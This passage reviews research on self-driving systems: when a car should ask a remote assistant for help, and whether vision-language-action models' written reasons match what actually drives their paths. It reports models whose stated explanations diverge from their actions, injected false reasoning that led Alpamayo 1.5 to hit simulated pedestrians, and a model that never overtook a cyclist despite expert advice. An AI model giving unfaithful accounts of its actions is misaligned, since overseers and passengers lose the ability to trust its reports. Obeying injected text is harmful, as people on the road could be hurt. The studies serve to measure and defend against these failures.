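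A method that needs less computation estimates uncertainty by running one network several times with random parts of it switched off. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, used it to find difficult situations for training, and compared the uncertainty with how often the simulated cars failed. The cars collided, left the road or did not finish in 1.01% of the least uncertain tenth of episodes and 14.96% of the most uncertain tenth. Uncertainty is therefore informative, but a car that asked for help throughout the most uncertain tenth would not have needed it in about 85% of those episodes, and would still have failed without asking in about 1% of the least uncertain tenth.

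The software can also generate many possible paths and measure how widely they spread. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a simple rule that used this spread raised the driving score on a CARLA benchmark by 1.7%. But a wide spread may mean either that none of the paths is reliable or just that the car could safely pass a parked van on either side.

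Another approach measures how far a new scene is from the training data. A network reduces each scene to a list of numbers, and the software compares the new list with the most similar ones stored from training. This works only if the numbers capture what matters for driving. A bright pink lorry might look very unusual but require no change of plan. Moving one cone by half a metre could close a lane but hardly change the numbers.

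*WorkDrive* (2026) describes a similar problem in vision-language models, which take in images and text. These models can see the cones, barriers and temporary signs at roadworks, but they tend to base their reasoning on things that were common in training, such as traffic lights and pedestrians, and so treat an unfamiliar street as a familiar one.

Engineers can also write explicit rules for when a car should ask for help. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025), a car that begins a minimal risk manoeuvre while nobody is monitoring it automatically sends a request to the remote operator. Such a rule is easy to test and predictable for the staff, but the request comes late because the car is already stopping. Rules also don't cover situations that their writers did not think of, and they depend on perception. A rule to ask for help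 when cones cross the lane does nothing if the software hasn't detected the cones.

Finally, the car can ask when its planner finds no safe path. This works when a street is completely blocked, but the planner may still find a path through a closed lane that is physically empty or across a trench that the sensors miss. One remedy is to improve the search for paths. *SAGE* (2026) uses a geometric program to propose paths through roadworks and a vision-language model to read the cones and signs and help choose among the paths. The official US manual on traffic signs limits any intervention. A car that reads the cones correctly has less need to ask.

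A car can also get stuck while it still has a safe path. *CARE Drive A Framework for Evaluating Reason-Responsiveness of Vision Language Models* (2026) tested how such models drive behind a cyclist when experts recommend overtaking but a strict reading of the rules does not allow it. Without further guidance, every combination of model and prompting method stayed behind the cyclist in all 30 runs. Some began to overtake once the prompt included human reasons for doing so. Because following a slow cyclist is safe, a system that asks for help only when its planner fails would never have asked in this situation.

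### Deciding whether a question is worth its cost

Even a car that knows it is uncertain should not always ask. Suppose it plans to drive on past the cones, and p is the chance that this is right. Let L be the loss from a wrong action, c the cost of waiting for an answer, and e the remote assistant's error rate. Driving on without asking has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Asking costs c every time, plus an average of eL because the assistant is sometimes wrong. Asking therefore pays when

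(1 − p)L > c + eL

Dividing both sides by L shows that the car should ask when its chance of error, 1 − p, is greater than c/L + e.

If a wrong action is a hundred times as bad as a wait, L can be 100 and c can be 1. If the assistant gives one wrong answer in a hundred, e is 0.01. The right-hand side is then 1 + 1 = 2, so the car should ask when its chance of error exceeds 2%. If the car is holding up a bus and c rises to 5, the threshold becomes 6%. A car with a 4% chance of error should ask in the first case and drive on in the second.

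The formula compares only driving on and asking, and leaves out staying stopped without asking anyone. This is why holding up a bus makes the car readier to enter a lane that may be closed, which seems odd. If staying stopped has a penalty S, the car should choose the smallest of (1 − p)L, c + eL and S. Suppose the car's chance of error, 1 − p, is 10% and c is 5. The penalty is then 10 for driving on and 6 for asking. If the car can probably learn the answer by watching the traffic for a few seconds, S might be 3, and it should wait. In front of a fire station, S could be the largest of the three. Tandon and colleagues argue, in effect, that designers have set S too low.

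The error rate e is probably not constant either. Remote assistants get questions that are hard for the software, and fog that hides the cones from the car also hides them in the assistant's pictures. If the assistant is wrong in 5% of such cases, the threshold rises from 2% to 6% even with c at 1. But the car may catch some wrong answers with its own checks, which would lower the threshold. The formula also uses a single L, although clipping a cone is much less serious than driving into a trench.

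The hardest quantity to estimate is p. If the software estimates its chance of error at 0.1% when it is really 30%, it will drive on at either threshold. Changing the penalty for waiting does not correct that estimate.

Some newer systems learn from experience to compare continuing alone with getting help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) concerns a robot that explores partly unknown terrain while a remote operator can suggest points to head for. One part of its network estimates the outcome if the robot continues alone, and another estimates the outcome with human help. The model also represents the operator's expertise, which allows for cases where the robot is in trouble but has no reason to ask because help would not improve the outcome.

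A real exchange may also take more than one question, which a single fixed c does not capture. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) points out that a driving agent chooses a sequence of exchanges, which use up time and attention while the vehicle continues to act. For example, the assistant might reply "Which cones?", and by the time the car has explained, the van behind may have closed the gap the car needed.

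### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that helps when the software's confidence is unreliable. It uses past cases to set a threshold, and it works even if the software's probabilities are inaccurate.

The first step is to collect a calibration set, a group of scenes for which people have recorded the right action. For each scene, the software calculates a score equal to 1 minus the confidence it gave to the right action. With n scenes and an error allowance of ε, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For 99 scenes and an allowance of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

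Suppose this score is 0.70. In a new scene, the software keeps every action whose own score is 0.70 or less, that is, those with a confidence of at least 0.30. At the cones, it might give a confidence of 0.55 to staying in the lane, 0.38 to moving left and 0.07 to stopping. Two actions remain, so the car asks the assistant and can offer those two as options. If staying in the lane had a confidence of 0.85 and nothing else exceeded 0.10, the car would stay in the lane without asking.

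The 90th score works because the new scene is assumed to resemble the old ones. If all 100 scenes come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so there is at least a 90% chance that its score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the others. When its score is no higher, the right action is among those that remain. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) states the usual assumption, called exchangeability, that shuffling the cases would not change their probabilities. In its experiment, the threshold triggers a backup controller when a robot is likely to spill a bottle, so the method can also switch a machine to a safer action without asking for help.

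The 90% figure is an average over scenes, so if 5% of a car's scenes involve roadworks, the method could drop the right action in every one of them and still meet the target. The result also depends on which 99 scenes are in the calibration set, and typically varies by about three percentage points from one set to another. A 10% error allowance would be far too lax for driving, but an allowance of one in a thousand needs at least 999 calibration scenes. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the car would have to keep every action and ask every time.

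*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to robots that use a language model to plan, in a system called KnowNo. In one example, a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model proposes four next steps, and the software adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". The model then gives a confidence to each. If exactly one passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows a human the options that passed.

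In the kitchen experiment, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of cases and asked for help in 67%. A simpler method that added up the model's confidences needed help in 81% of cases to reach the same success rate. With no help, the robot succeeded in 62% of cases. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than the alternatives across their experiments. KnowNo still asked often when a robot arm had to sort toy food according to a person's preferences. It completed 74% of the tasks, against a target of 75%, but asked at least one question in 92% of them.

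They also tested a method that put the same question to the language model 20 times with different examples in the prompt. In some scenes the model never picked the right option, so that option's estimated probability was zero. Checking whether models agree does not catch confident mistakes of this kind. Conformal prediction limits how often they happen, but cannot eliminate them or identify them when they occur. For example, if the software gives a probability of 0.95 to driving on when the lane is closed, only that action remains and the car drives on.

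The limit weakens when the road differs from the calibration data. A threshold set on dry streets in daylight might be much too permissive for roadworks on a wet night, because the software may be just as confident there but wrong more often. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) says that the guarantees "collapse" after such a change. Rahaman's remedy uses a generative model to represent the new conditions and leaves a margin for the difference between that model and reality. The evidence so far comes from simulation. The method also needs a bound on how far the model can be from the real street, which is hard to know on a street the car has never seen.

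A car can cause such a change itself. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) points out that pedestrians react to how a car drives, so a new driving policy changes the behaviour that the old calibration data describe. If a software update makes the car stop more readily at crossings, people may step out in front of it more often. The paper therefore proposes updating the policy gradually and calculating how much each update could change people's behaviour.

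KnowNo also assumes that the text given to the language model describes all the relevant objects, and that the robot can carry out whatever it plans. Both assumptions could fail at the cones, where the main danger may be something the cameras have missed. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses part of this problem for robots that turn images and text directly into movement. It sets the threshold for asking according to whether complete runs of a task succeed, because an uncertain move can leave the robot in a worse position several steps later. For example, a car might enter a row of cones that seems passable and later have no room to turn back.

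### Asking a simulated operator in moving traffic

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LAVQA*, tested what happens when an answer arrives late. When the car enters an area of high uncertainty or the risk of a collision starts to rise, it sends a remote operator a view of the scene with a short question, such as "Is the gap sufficient to turn?" The operator picks an answer such as "turn" or "stop", and the car rejects answers that are out of date or physically impossible. The system also shows a map of where collisions are likely, adjusted for the expected delay.

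The researchers ran 100 trials in CARLA for each combination of manoeuvre and delay. A program took the place of the human operator. It calculated the probability of a collision and held the car back if this exceeded 30%. In the baseline, the program assumed the car would receive its answer immediately, while with LAVQA it took the delay into account. The table gives the share of trials that ended in a collision, with the baseline first and LAVQA second.

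| Manoeuvre | 200 ms delay | 300 ms delay | 400 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging towards oncoming traffic | 100% / 16% | 100% / 37% | 100% / 66% |
| Right turn | 80.8% / 9.0% | 82.8% / 34.0% | 97.3% / 72.8% |
| Left turn | 46.0% / 12.0% | 49.0% / 16.3% | 53.8% / 37.1% |

The best result was for the right turn at 200 milliseconds, where collisions fell almost ninefold. The researchers made the trials dangerous by design, recording the car's path on an empty road and then putting another vehicle in its way, so the figures don't estimate how often a real car would crash. The trials also compare two ways of answering, and give little evidence about whether the car asked at the right moments.

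The benefit shrinks quickly as the delay grows. Xie and colleagues include the operator's thinking time in the delay, and nobody could reliably read a question, look at a junction and answer in 400 milliseconds. If an answer takes seconds, as it does at Waymo, a remote assistant probably shouldn't be choosing gaps in moving traffic, even with a good risk map. The simulated car also keeps following its original plan while it waits, unlike a taxi that has stopped at the cones.

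### What a perfect helper hides

The people and programs that give help in these tests are usually right. Filos and colleagues' car asked for demonstrations from CARLA's built-in autopilot, which has direct access to the state of the simulated world. The car succeeded more often as it received more demonstrations, so the software could learn from good answers. The test does not show what it would have learnt from a tired person who misread the scene. Ren and colleagues state that their guarantee requires the human to help faithfully.

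If the helper were perfect, e in the cost formula would be zero, and the threshold for asking in the first example would fall from 2% to 1%. More importantly, a system with a perfect helper can always improve its results by asking more often.

One of Ren and colleagues' own tests illustrates this. They replaced KnowNo's language model with GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias towards certain answer letters regardless of the question. The share of correct plans stayed at 87% because the system asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. They present this as evidence that the method is robust, which is true statistically, but the extra help concealed a considerably worse planner. If people had answered 5% of the questions wrongly, the success rate would have fallen by about three percentage points with the original model and about four with GPT-3.5, and by more if the system had asked still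 more often.

Recorded drives also can't show how other traffic would react to the model's choices. If a bystander's instruction leads the model to choose a different path from the human driver's, the other cars still move as they did in the recording, and the model gets a worse score even if its path was better. Tests that let traffic react, such as LAVQA, use simulated vehicles and a simulated operator. That operator is always available, unlike Waymo's assistants during the San Francisco power cut.

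## How a driving system puts its reasons into words, and whether those are its real reasons

Suppose the taxi is driving towards the cones at 25 mph when it brakes hard. A traffic light beyond the roadworks is red, and a worker has just stepped out from behind a van. The software is braking for the worker. If the red light had been the only reason to stop, the car would have kept its speed for another couple of seconds. The passenger sees one sentence about the stop on a screen, and whether that sentence mentions the worker or the light depends a good deal on how the software produces it.

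### One braking event, three explanations

The easiest way to add explanations to an existing car is to have a separate model describe each decision after the driving software has made it. The model receives the camera images and is told that the car is slowing down, then writes a sentence that fits both. It has no access to the planner's calculations. If the car is slowing for traffic cones while the light is red, the model may well write "Stopping because the light is red", since cars often stop for red lights. That sentence describes the street accurately but gives the wrong cause. The design's advantages are that it works with any driving software and that a bad sentence cannot affect the driving.

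Another design fills in templates from the planner's internal state. Suppose the planner compares several paths and discards those that would end in a collision. It may record that it discarded "continue in lane" because of a predicted conflict in 1.8 seconds with object 14, a pedestrian on the right. The software inserts the object and its position into "Braking for [object] [position]", and the passenger reads "Braking for a pedestrian on the right". This sentence would be faithful to the planner's reason even if object 14 was really a cone. But the planner may have discarded twenty paths for different reasons, and the software needs a rule for choosing which reason to report. The design also requires a planner that keeps such records, and a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking does not keep them.

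A vision-language-action model writes a reason as part of producing the car's path. The most heavily tested example is Alpamayo, a family of open models from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how it works. A vision-language model takes in images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt. It then writes a "chain of causation", a short text linking a decision to its cause, such as "Slow down for the worker stepping into the lane". Another network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into values for acceleration and curvature, which the software converts into a path.

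While it refines those numbers, the action expert can use everything the vision-language model has stored about the images, the car's motion, the prompt and the sentence. The path therefore need not be based on the sentence, even though the sentence comes first. The action expert could detect the worker from the stored image information and brake even if the sentence mentioned only the red light.

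The basic training does not rule this out, because neither part of the training score directly measures whether the path depends on the sentence. One part measures how well the model predicts a reference sentence, and the other measures how well the action expert reproduces recorded driving.

*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reports that the model can produce several possible paths for the same scene, each paired with reasoning. The car can follow only one path, so its screen would have to show the reasoning paired with that path.

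In some models, the text and the path are even more loosely connected. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), these models produce both from the same visual features, without making the path depend explicitly on the text. They do this because writing out long reasoning takes too much time for real-time driving. A sentence from such a model is not much better evidence of why the car acted as it did than a sentence from a separate model that describes the car's behaviour.

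### Whose explanations the models learn from

Much of this research goes back to BDD-X, a dataset that Jinkyu Kim, Anna Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*. It pairs dashcam videos of human-driven cars with statements of what the car did and why. The drivers did not write these statements. *X-Blocks* (Zadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the writers as crowd workers who had passed a test, knew American driving rules and wrote from the point of view of a driving instructor. They watched clips of about 40 seconds, in which they could see a red light but could not tell whether the driver had braked because of a noise or a glance in the mirror. A model trained on BDD-X therefore learns to give the reasons an informed observer would guess.

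*X-Blocks*, from February 2026, examines the language of 16,392 of these explanations, which average 13.8 words. Zadeh and colleagues had language models sort the explanations into 32 driving situations, and the models' labels matched human labels in 91.45% of cases. By analysing the grammar, the researchers found that the explanations follow a limited number of sentence patterns, which vary with the situation. They turned these patterns into templates with slots for items such as the agent, a verb for moving or stopping, an object and a cause.

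Such patterns could help a designer write templates that sound natural, but the planner still has to supply the right cause. Zadeh and colleagues also argue that an explanation given during or just before an action should focus on the most important cause, because people have little time to take it in. At the cones, the explanation would mention the worker and leave out the light, so the system would have to identify which of them mattered more.

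*NARRATE* (Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) presents a dataset in which the drivers explain their own actions. Thirty experienced drivers and five driving instructors each drove an instrumented car for about 40 minutes on a fixed route through Brisbane, Australia. Some explained their decisions as they drove, and a researcher in the front seat asked about other decisions just after a manoeuvre, when it was safe. After the drive, participants watched 15-second clips of events they had not yet explained fully and answered up to four questions: what they did, why, what they had noticed and what could have happened otherwise. The dataset covers 2,050 events. The median explanation was 13 words long in the car and 19 words afterwards.

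Annotators marked which parts of situation awareness each explanation expressed. The table gives the share of explanations that contained each part.

| Part of the explanation | In the car | After the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Something the driver noticed | 89.0% | 83.3% |
| What it meant for the driving | 93.6% | 91.3% |
| What might happen next | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 59.1% | 58.6% |

A full explanation of this kind at the cones would be "A worker has stepped out, so I'm braking in case he walks into the lane." Asking what could have happened otherwise invites people to talk about the future, but this is unlikely to be the main reason they did so, because drivers mentioned the future about as often in the car.

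The figure for anticipation is less reliable than the others. In a check on 303 items, two annotators found anticipation in 72% and 60% of them, while a third found it in only 13%. Zadeh and colleagues attributed the low figure to a different interpretation of the category and settled the anticipation labels without that annotator. A single annotator labelled about 85% of the dataset. The estimate of how often drivers explain their actions by anticipating what will happen therefore depends heavily on how the annotator defines anticipation.

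About 9% of the events concern something the driver did not do, such as not stopping or not changing lane. An automated car would need to explain this kind of inaction if it stayed behind the cones while other traffic drove round them. Drivers are also more likely than crowd workers to know why they acted, although they can misjudge their own reasons, particularly after rewatching the event on video.

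### A taxi that explains only conflicts

Passengers would soon tire of a car that explained every change of speed. The passenger-directed taxi in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, from June 2026, uses a language model to decide when to speak. Once the passenger has confirmed a request for fast driving, comfortable driving or a stop, a neural network trained by trial and error chooses a change of speed every second. It bases each choice on eight numbers: the request, the car's speed, the speed limit, the distance to the vehicle in front and the difference in speed between the two, the distance and colour of the next traffic light, and the distance to the nearest person crossing the street.

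The language-model module decides whether to explain the car's behaviour based on the confirmed request, a short description of what the car is doing and a readable summary of the surroundings within 50 metres. It must call for an explanation only if the car's action clearly conflicts with the request, or delays it, for a clear safety reason, such as when the car brakes after the passenger has asked to go faster. If it does, another module receives the same inputs and writes one or two friendly sentences about the most safety-relevant thing nearby.

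The researchers tested the taxi in SUMO, a traffic simulator, on a street with one lane in each direction, two junctions with traffic lights and a pedestrian crossing without lights. The taxi completed 25 runs in each driving style, at various traffic levels, without a collision. It averaged 4.51 metres per second in fast mode and 4.40 in comfort mode, a difference of less than 3%. The gap to the vehicle ahead differed much more, averaging 3.0 seconds in fast mode and 6.4 in comfort mode.

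The module that interprets requests got 32 out of 33 right. It mistook the other, a request to stop, for a request for comfort. That error could be dangerous, although the confirmation question gives the passenger a chance to catch it.

The researchers judged the other two modules only qualitatively. They found that explanations appeared when red lights, crossings or short gaps prevented the car from doing what the passenger wanted, and that explanations of small speed changes added little. In one of their examples of an effective explanation, the taxi accelerates "to smoothly merge with traffic ahead". The taxi could not have been merging, because the street has only one lane in each direction and the network cannot steer.

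The module that writes the sentence has no information about what made the network choose the action. It is instructed to find the most safety-relevant reason in the car's surroundings, so it will tend to mention a red light whether or not the light affected the network's choice.

The rule for when to explain also keeps the car silent in a case where the passenger is likely to be most puzzled. If the car slows for no visible reason, there is no clear safety reason, so the car doesn't explain. It might not explain a gentle stop at the cones either if the passenger had asked for comfort, because stopping gently doesn't conflict with that request.

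### Driving models that write their reasons

NVIDIA has released two new Alpamayo models since the summer. Alpamayo 2 Super, designed for robotaxis and other automated vehicles, outputs a path, a chain of reasoning and the car's driving intention, according to the Chinese news brief *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署* (TMTPost, August 2026). The model's licence lets companies adapt it and use it commercially. A smaller model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, followed in November. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) explains that reasoning models must work within the car's onboard computing power and response-time limits.

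Wayve and Waymo have also built models of this type. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes Wayve's LINGO-2 as a model that can take in images along with route information or language, and output commentary and a path. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo's EMMA writes a four-part rationale before it outputs its path. Most of the tests below involve editing a model's text partway through its calculation, which requires a copy of the model. This helps explain why so much of the evidence concerns Alpamayo, which anyone can download.

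Written reasoning could improve a model's driving without being faithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves performance, and treats faithfulness as a separate property. For example, learning to write about pedestrians might teach a model to detect them better, even if it later plans its path without using the sentence.

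The evidence that reasoning improves driving is mixed. Leiphone's *英伟达博客发声* reports a 48.9% improvement for Alpamayo 2 Edge in closed-loop tests, where the model's actions affect what it sees next. The system combines causal reasoning with diffusion, which refines random numbers into a path, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the reasoning.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tried to isolate the effect of the written reasoning by training models with and without parts of their input. Removing the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's own motion and its route lowered them a lot. The paper proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not drive the plan. But a car's recent motion and route often predict its next few seconds well, so a test on recorded drives may leave little for reasoning to improve. Reasoning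 might still help in rare situations such as the cones.

Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 samples. One version had received additional training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The additional training often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. But side-to-side accuracy improved most reliably when the reasoning had improved too, so the reasoning and the path were somewhat related.

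KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only driving model with 68 million parameters, which took less than a day to train on eight chips. It scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the AlpaSim simulator, although Alpamayo 1.5 has about 150 times as many parameters. Evidently, a driving system can do well in that simulator without a large language model and without explaining itself.

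### Why a convincing sentence is weak evidence

Researchers have often graded explanations by how closely they match sentences that people wrote about the same event. When Zadeh and colleagues graded several text generators this way on *NARRATE*, the best score for shared four-word sequences was 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. They point out that people can explain the same event correctly in different words, so a low score does not mean an explanation is bad.

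A high score does not make an explanation faithful either. If a crowd worker watching the taxi noticed the red light first, "Stopping because the light is red" would match the worker's reference sentence perfectly and still be wrong about why the taxi stopped. If the planner had mistaken a cone for a pedestrian, a faithful sentence about a pedestrian would not match anything a person wrote. These scores measure how well a model predicts what people write about driving, not how accurately it reports its own decision.

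*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand what matters in a scene. It sorts objects into those that affect the car now, those that could soon affect it and those that are irrelevant. At a junction, these might be a green light, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and a parked car. Models answer questions such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly. Four did worse than chance, which is about 46% because most questions are yes-or-no and the rest have four options.

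The answer key required a lot of judgement, since a language model drafted the diagrams of what affects what and human reviewers changed 46% of them. Chembu and colleagues found no statistical relationship between how well a model answered the questions and how accurately it predicted paths. A model that can correctly explain what should affect a car may therefore not be using that knowledge when it drives.

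Another way to check a stated reason is to compare the sentence with the path. Yu and colleagues did this by hand for 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5. They rejected 50 of the sentences as unreliable, 43 of them because what the cameras showed did not properly support the reason. Of the remaining 100, 26 did not match the path, which left 74 outputs with both a reliable sentence and a matching path. The sentences were reliable in 61 of the 75 cases that involved keeping to a lane, but in only 16 of the 42 that involved changing lanes. Yu and colleagues chose scenes for variety, so these figures do not show how often the model fails in everyday driving.

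A mismatch between the system's explanation and the car's behaviour is a clear sign of trouble. Even when the two match, the explanation may not be the real reason. In the opening example, "Slowing for the red light" matches the braking, but the sentence and the path can agree simply because the same images led to both.

### Changing the reasoning to see if the path follows

A more direct test replaces the model's reasoning and keeps everything else the same. If the path depends on the reasoning, the path should change to match the new reasoning.

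Nguyen and colleagues at Uber ran this test on Alpamayo and on ORION, another vision-language-action model, in the CARLA simulator. They first fed each model its own text through the editing software and confirmed that the path did not change. They then gave Alpamayo 1.5 false reasoning about an obstacle on an empty road. After 5.9 seconds, the car had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal when the false obstacle was a car ahead, and 14.9 metres less when it was a pedestrian. Instructions to accelerate lengthened the model's predicted path slightly but made no reliable difference to the distance it drove.

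ORION's text also affected its path, but not through its meaning. Inserting reasoning that had previously accompanied braking shortened the predicted path in 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. Inserting the same words shuffled into nonsense had almost the same effect. Repeating the word "depicts" shortened the path by 0.85 metres, nearly twice as much as the braking text.

Before these edits, ORION would have looked more faithful than Alpamayo 1.5. ORION's stated intention agreed with its action in 74–100% of cases, depending on the situation, while Alpamayo's agreement fell as low as 13% when it approached a stopped car. Alpamayo had often already slowed to a crawl while its stated intention was still to slow down.

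Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran similar tests on recordings of real driving. They measured the average distance between the original path and the one the model produced after an edit. Even a harmless change of wording can move the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

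effect of an edit = distance after the edit − distance after a paraphrase

They deleted the reasoning in one test and changed its decision in another, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". For comparison, they also blanked out the camera images. The table gives the average effects in metres. The ORION figures come from a different set of recordings.

| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
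|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |

Deleting the reasoning text affected ORION and AutoVLA, another model that writes its reasoning before its path, more than changing the text's meaning did. With Alpamayo 1.5, deleting the reasoning had no more effect than rewording it, but contradicting it changed the path. This is likely because the reasoning normally repeats what the model can already get from the images, and makes a difference mainly when it conflicts with them.

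Manalu and colleagues call the connection weak because changes of meaning had much less effect than blanking the cameras. Even in Alpamayo 1.5, which responded most to these changes, rewriting the decision had only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. But this is a demanding comparison, because a model without cameras is almost blind. Rewriting the decision still moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by about two metres, which is enough to matter on a street with cones.

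Although their conclusions seem to differ, both studies found that ORION ignores the meaning of its text and that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to its text more consistently than Alpamayo R1. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the stronger response to reinforcement learning aimed at making the reasoning and the action agree, but they note that version 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. They warn that the effects they measured are probably upper limits, because Alpamayo was trained on real footage and the simulated images may have weakened its vision and made it rely more on the text.

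Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models went in the direction they had announced. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 cases on one set of recordings and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo R1 did so less than half the time, in 71 of 155 cases and 59 of 121 respectively.

These figures probably overstate the contradiction. The test checked whether the path ended to the left or right of where it began, but a car can nudge left within its lane and still end up further right if the road bends that way. Yu and colleagues point out that a curve can look like a lane change in raw coordinates. AutoVLA also received driving instructions, and its left and right paths ended about seven metres apart, so its text may have described full turns, which are easier to recognise. The comparison still shows that high agreement doesn't establish faithfulness, because AutoVLA's paths matched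 its stated directions but changed little when the meaning of its text was changed.

### Removing the cause from the scene

Editing the text shows whether the words affect the path. Researchers can test whether the stated cause also affects it by removing that cause from the camera images. If the taxi's explanation is that it is braking for the worker, they can use software to erase him from every image and run the model again. A faithful model should then stop braking for him and leave him out of its explanation.

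Manalu and colleagues edited out 157 objects cited by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 cited by Alpamayo R1 and 104 cited by AutoVLA, along with their shadows and reflections. They discarded edits that left visible traces, such as the glow of a removed car's brake lights. The missing object consistently disappeared from the models' explanations, but the new path did not always match the newly stated manoeuvre. In one example, a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane, and Alpamayo 1.5's stated manoeuvre was a nudge to the right. With the truck removed, the stated manoeuvre changed to a nudge to the left, but the path stayed about the same.

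The reasons in these models therefore depend on what the cameras show, but their connection to the car's actions is weaker. If the path stays the same after the cited object disappears, the object probably did not determine the path, although another object may also have justified the same manoeuvre. In the opening example, the taxi would eventually brake for the red light even if the worker vanished, so a test would have to measure when and how hard it braked.

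A different test disturbs the model's sensor data without targeting a particular object. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, in which Alpamayo R1's path moved 5.3 times as far when its written reasoning changed as when it did not. A change in reasoning is therefore a useful warning sign, but the disturbed images could have changed both the reasoning and the path.

Models can learn to do better on some of these tests. Foutter and colleagues trained a separate model, called Pinocchio, to check whether a driving model's description fits the scene, its reason follows from the description, and its action follows from the reason. They then rewarded the driving model for passing these checks. They report that this improved faithfulness by 18% compared with training on path accuracy alone, and by 4% compared with training that also rewarded agreement between reasoning and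 action. On scenes artificially edited to include rare hazards, such as a fallen tree, the new model responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading existing model. They acknowledge that a model could pass every check and still calculate its action in some other way.

### How much of the cause a passenger needs

One reply to these results is that an explanation can be useful without reproducing everything that happened inside the software. A passenger, for example, has no use for a list of the numbers that influenced a neural network. Li and colleagues recommend adjusting the amount of detail to the person's experience, because too much information can overload people.

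When training the passenger-directed taxi, for example, its designers placed an imaginary vehicle of zero length at the stop line whenever the light turned yellow or red or a pedestrian appeared. This let the network treat stopping at a light as the familiar task of stopping behind another car. A literal account of why it braked might therefore be "There is a vehicle ahead", which would confuse a passenger looking at an empty road. "The light is red" is more useful and also true, since the red light is the reason the imaginary vehicle was there.

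The reply justifies leaving things out and describing the cause in ordinary terms, but not naming something that made no difference. A passenger who reads that the taxi is stopping for the red light will expect it to move when the light turns green, and may be alarmed if it stays put because the worker is still in the road. A reasonable standard for passengers is that the car would have behaved differently without the thing the explanation mentions, though an engineer investigating a fault needs more detail.

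A car whose path depended completely on what it wrote would meet a stricter standard, but it could be dangerous. Under Foutter and colleagues' formal definition of faithfulness, changing a written decision from "keep lane" to "turn right" must make the car turn right, and the images must not be able to restore the original plan. Such a car would also follow a false sentence. When Nguyen and colleagues kept telling Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. Without the false text, it had stopped every time. With the false text, it still stopped for a car blocking the lane, perhaps because a car is harder to miss.

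Nguyen and colleagues conclude that closely connecting the written reasoning to the driving makes the reasoning informative but lets its mistakes reach the steering and brakes. A looser connection protects the driving from those mistakes, but the reasoning then explains the driving poorly. They suggest catching false statements before they affect the path, or limiting how much the text can influence safety-critical decisions.

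A monitor can also compare the sentence with the planned path before the car acts. Yu and colleagues built one that accounts for lane positions, so that it doesn't mistake a bend for a lane change. Among the outputs with reliable reasoning, 27% of the paths that contradicted their sentences were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that matched, and the monitor flagged most of the unsafe contradictions. False alarms were common, and two of the nine unsafe paths matched their sentences, so the monitor could not replace other safety checks. But it could stop the system from showing the passenger a sentence that contradicts what the car is about to do.

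## Explaining the car's behaviour to passengers: experiments, surveys and reports from riders

A true explanation of why the taxi stopped may still not help the passenger much. An explanation could make them more comfortable, lead them to say they trust the car, or help them understand what it will do next. It could also help them judge which situations the car handles well, so that they rely on it only in those. It can achieve one of these without the others. For example, "Everything is under control" might comfort a passenger whose taxi has stopped at traffic cones, but it gives them no information about the lane, the car or the wait.

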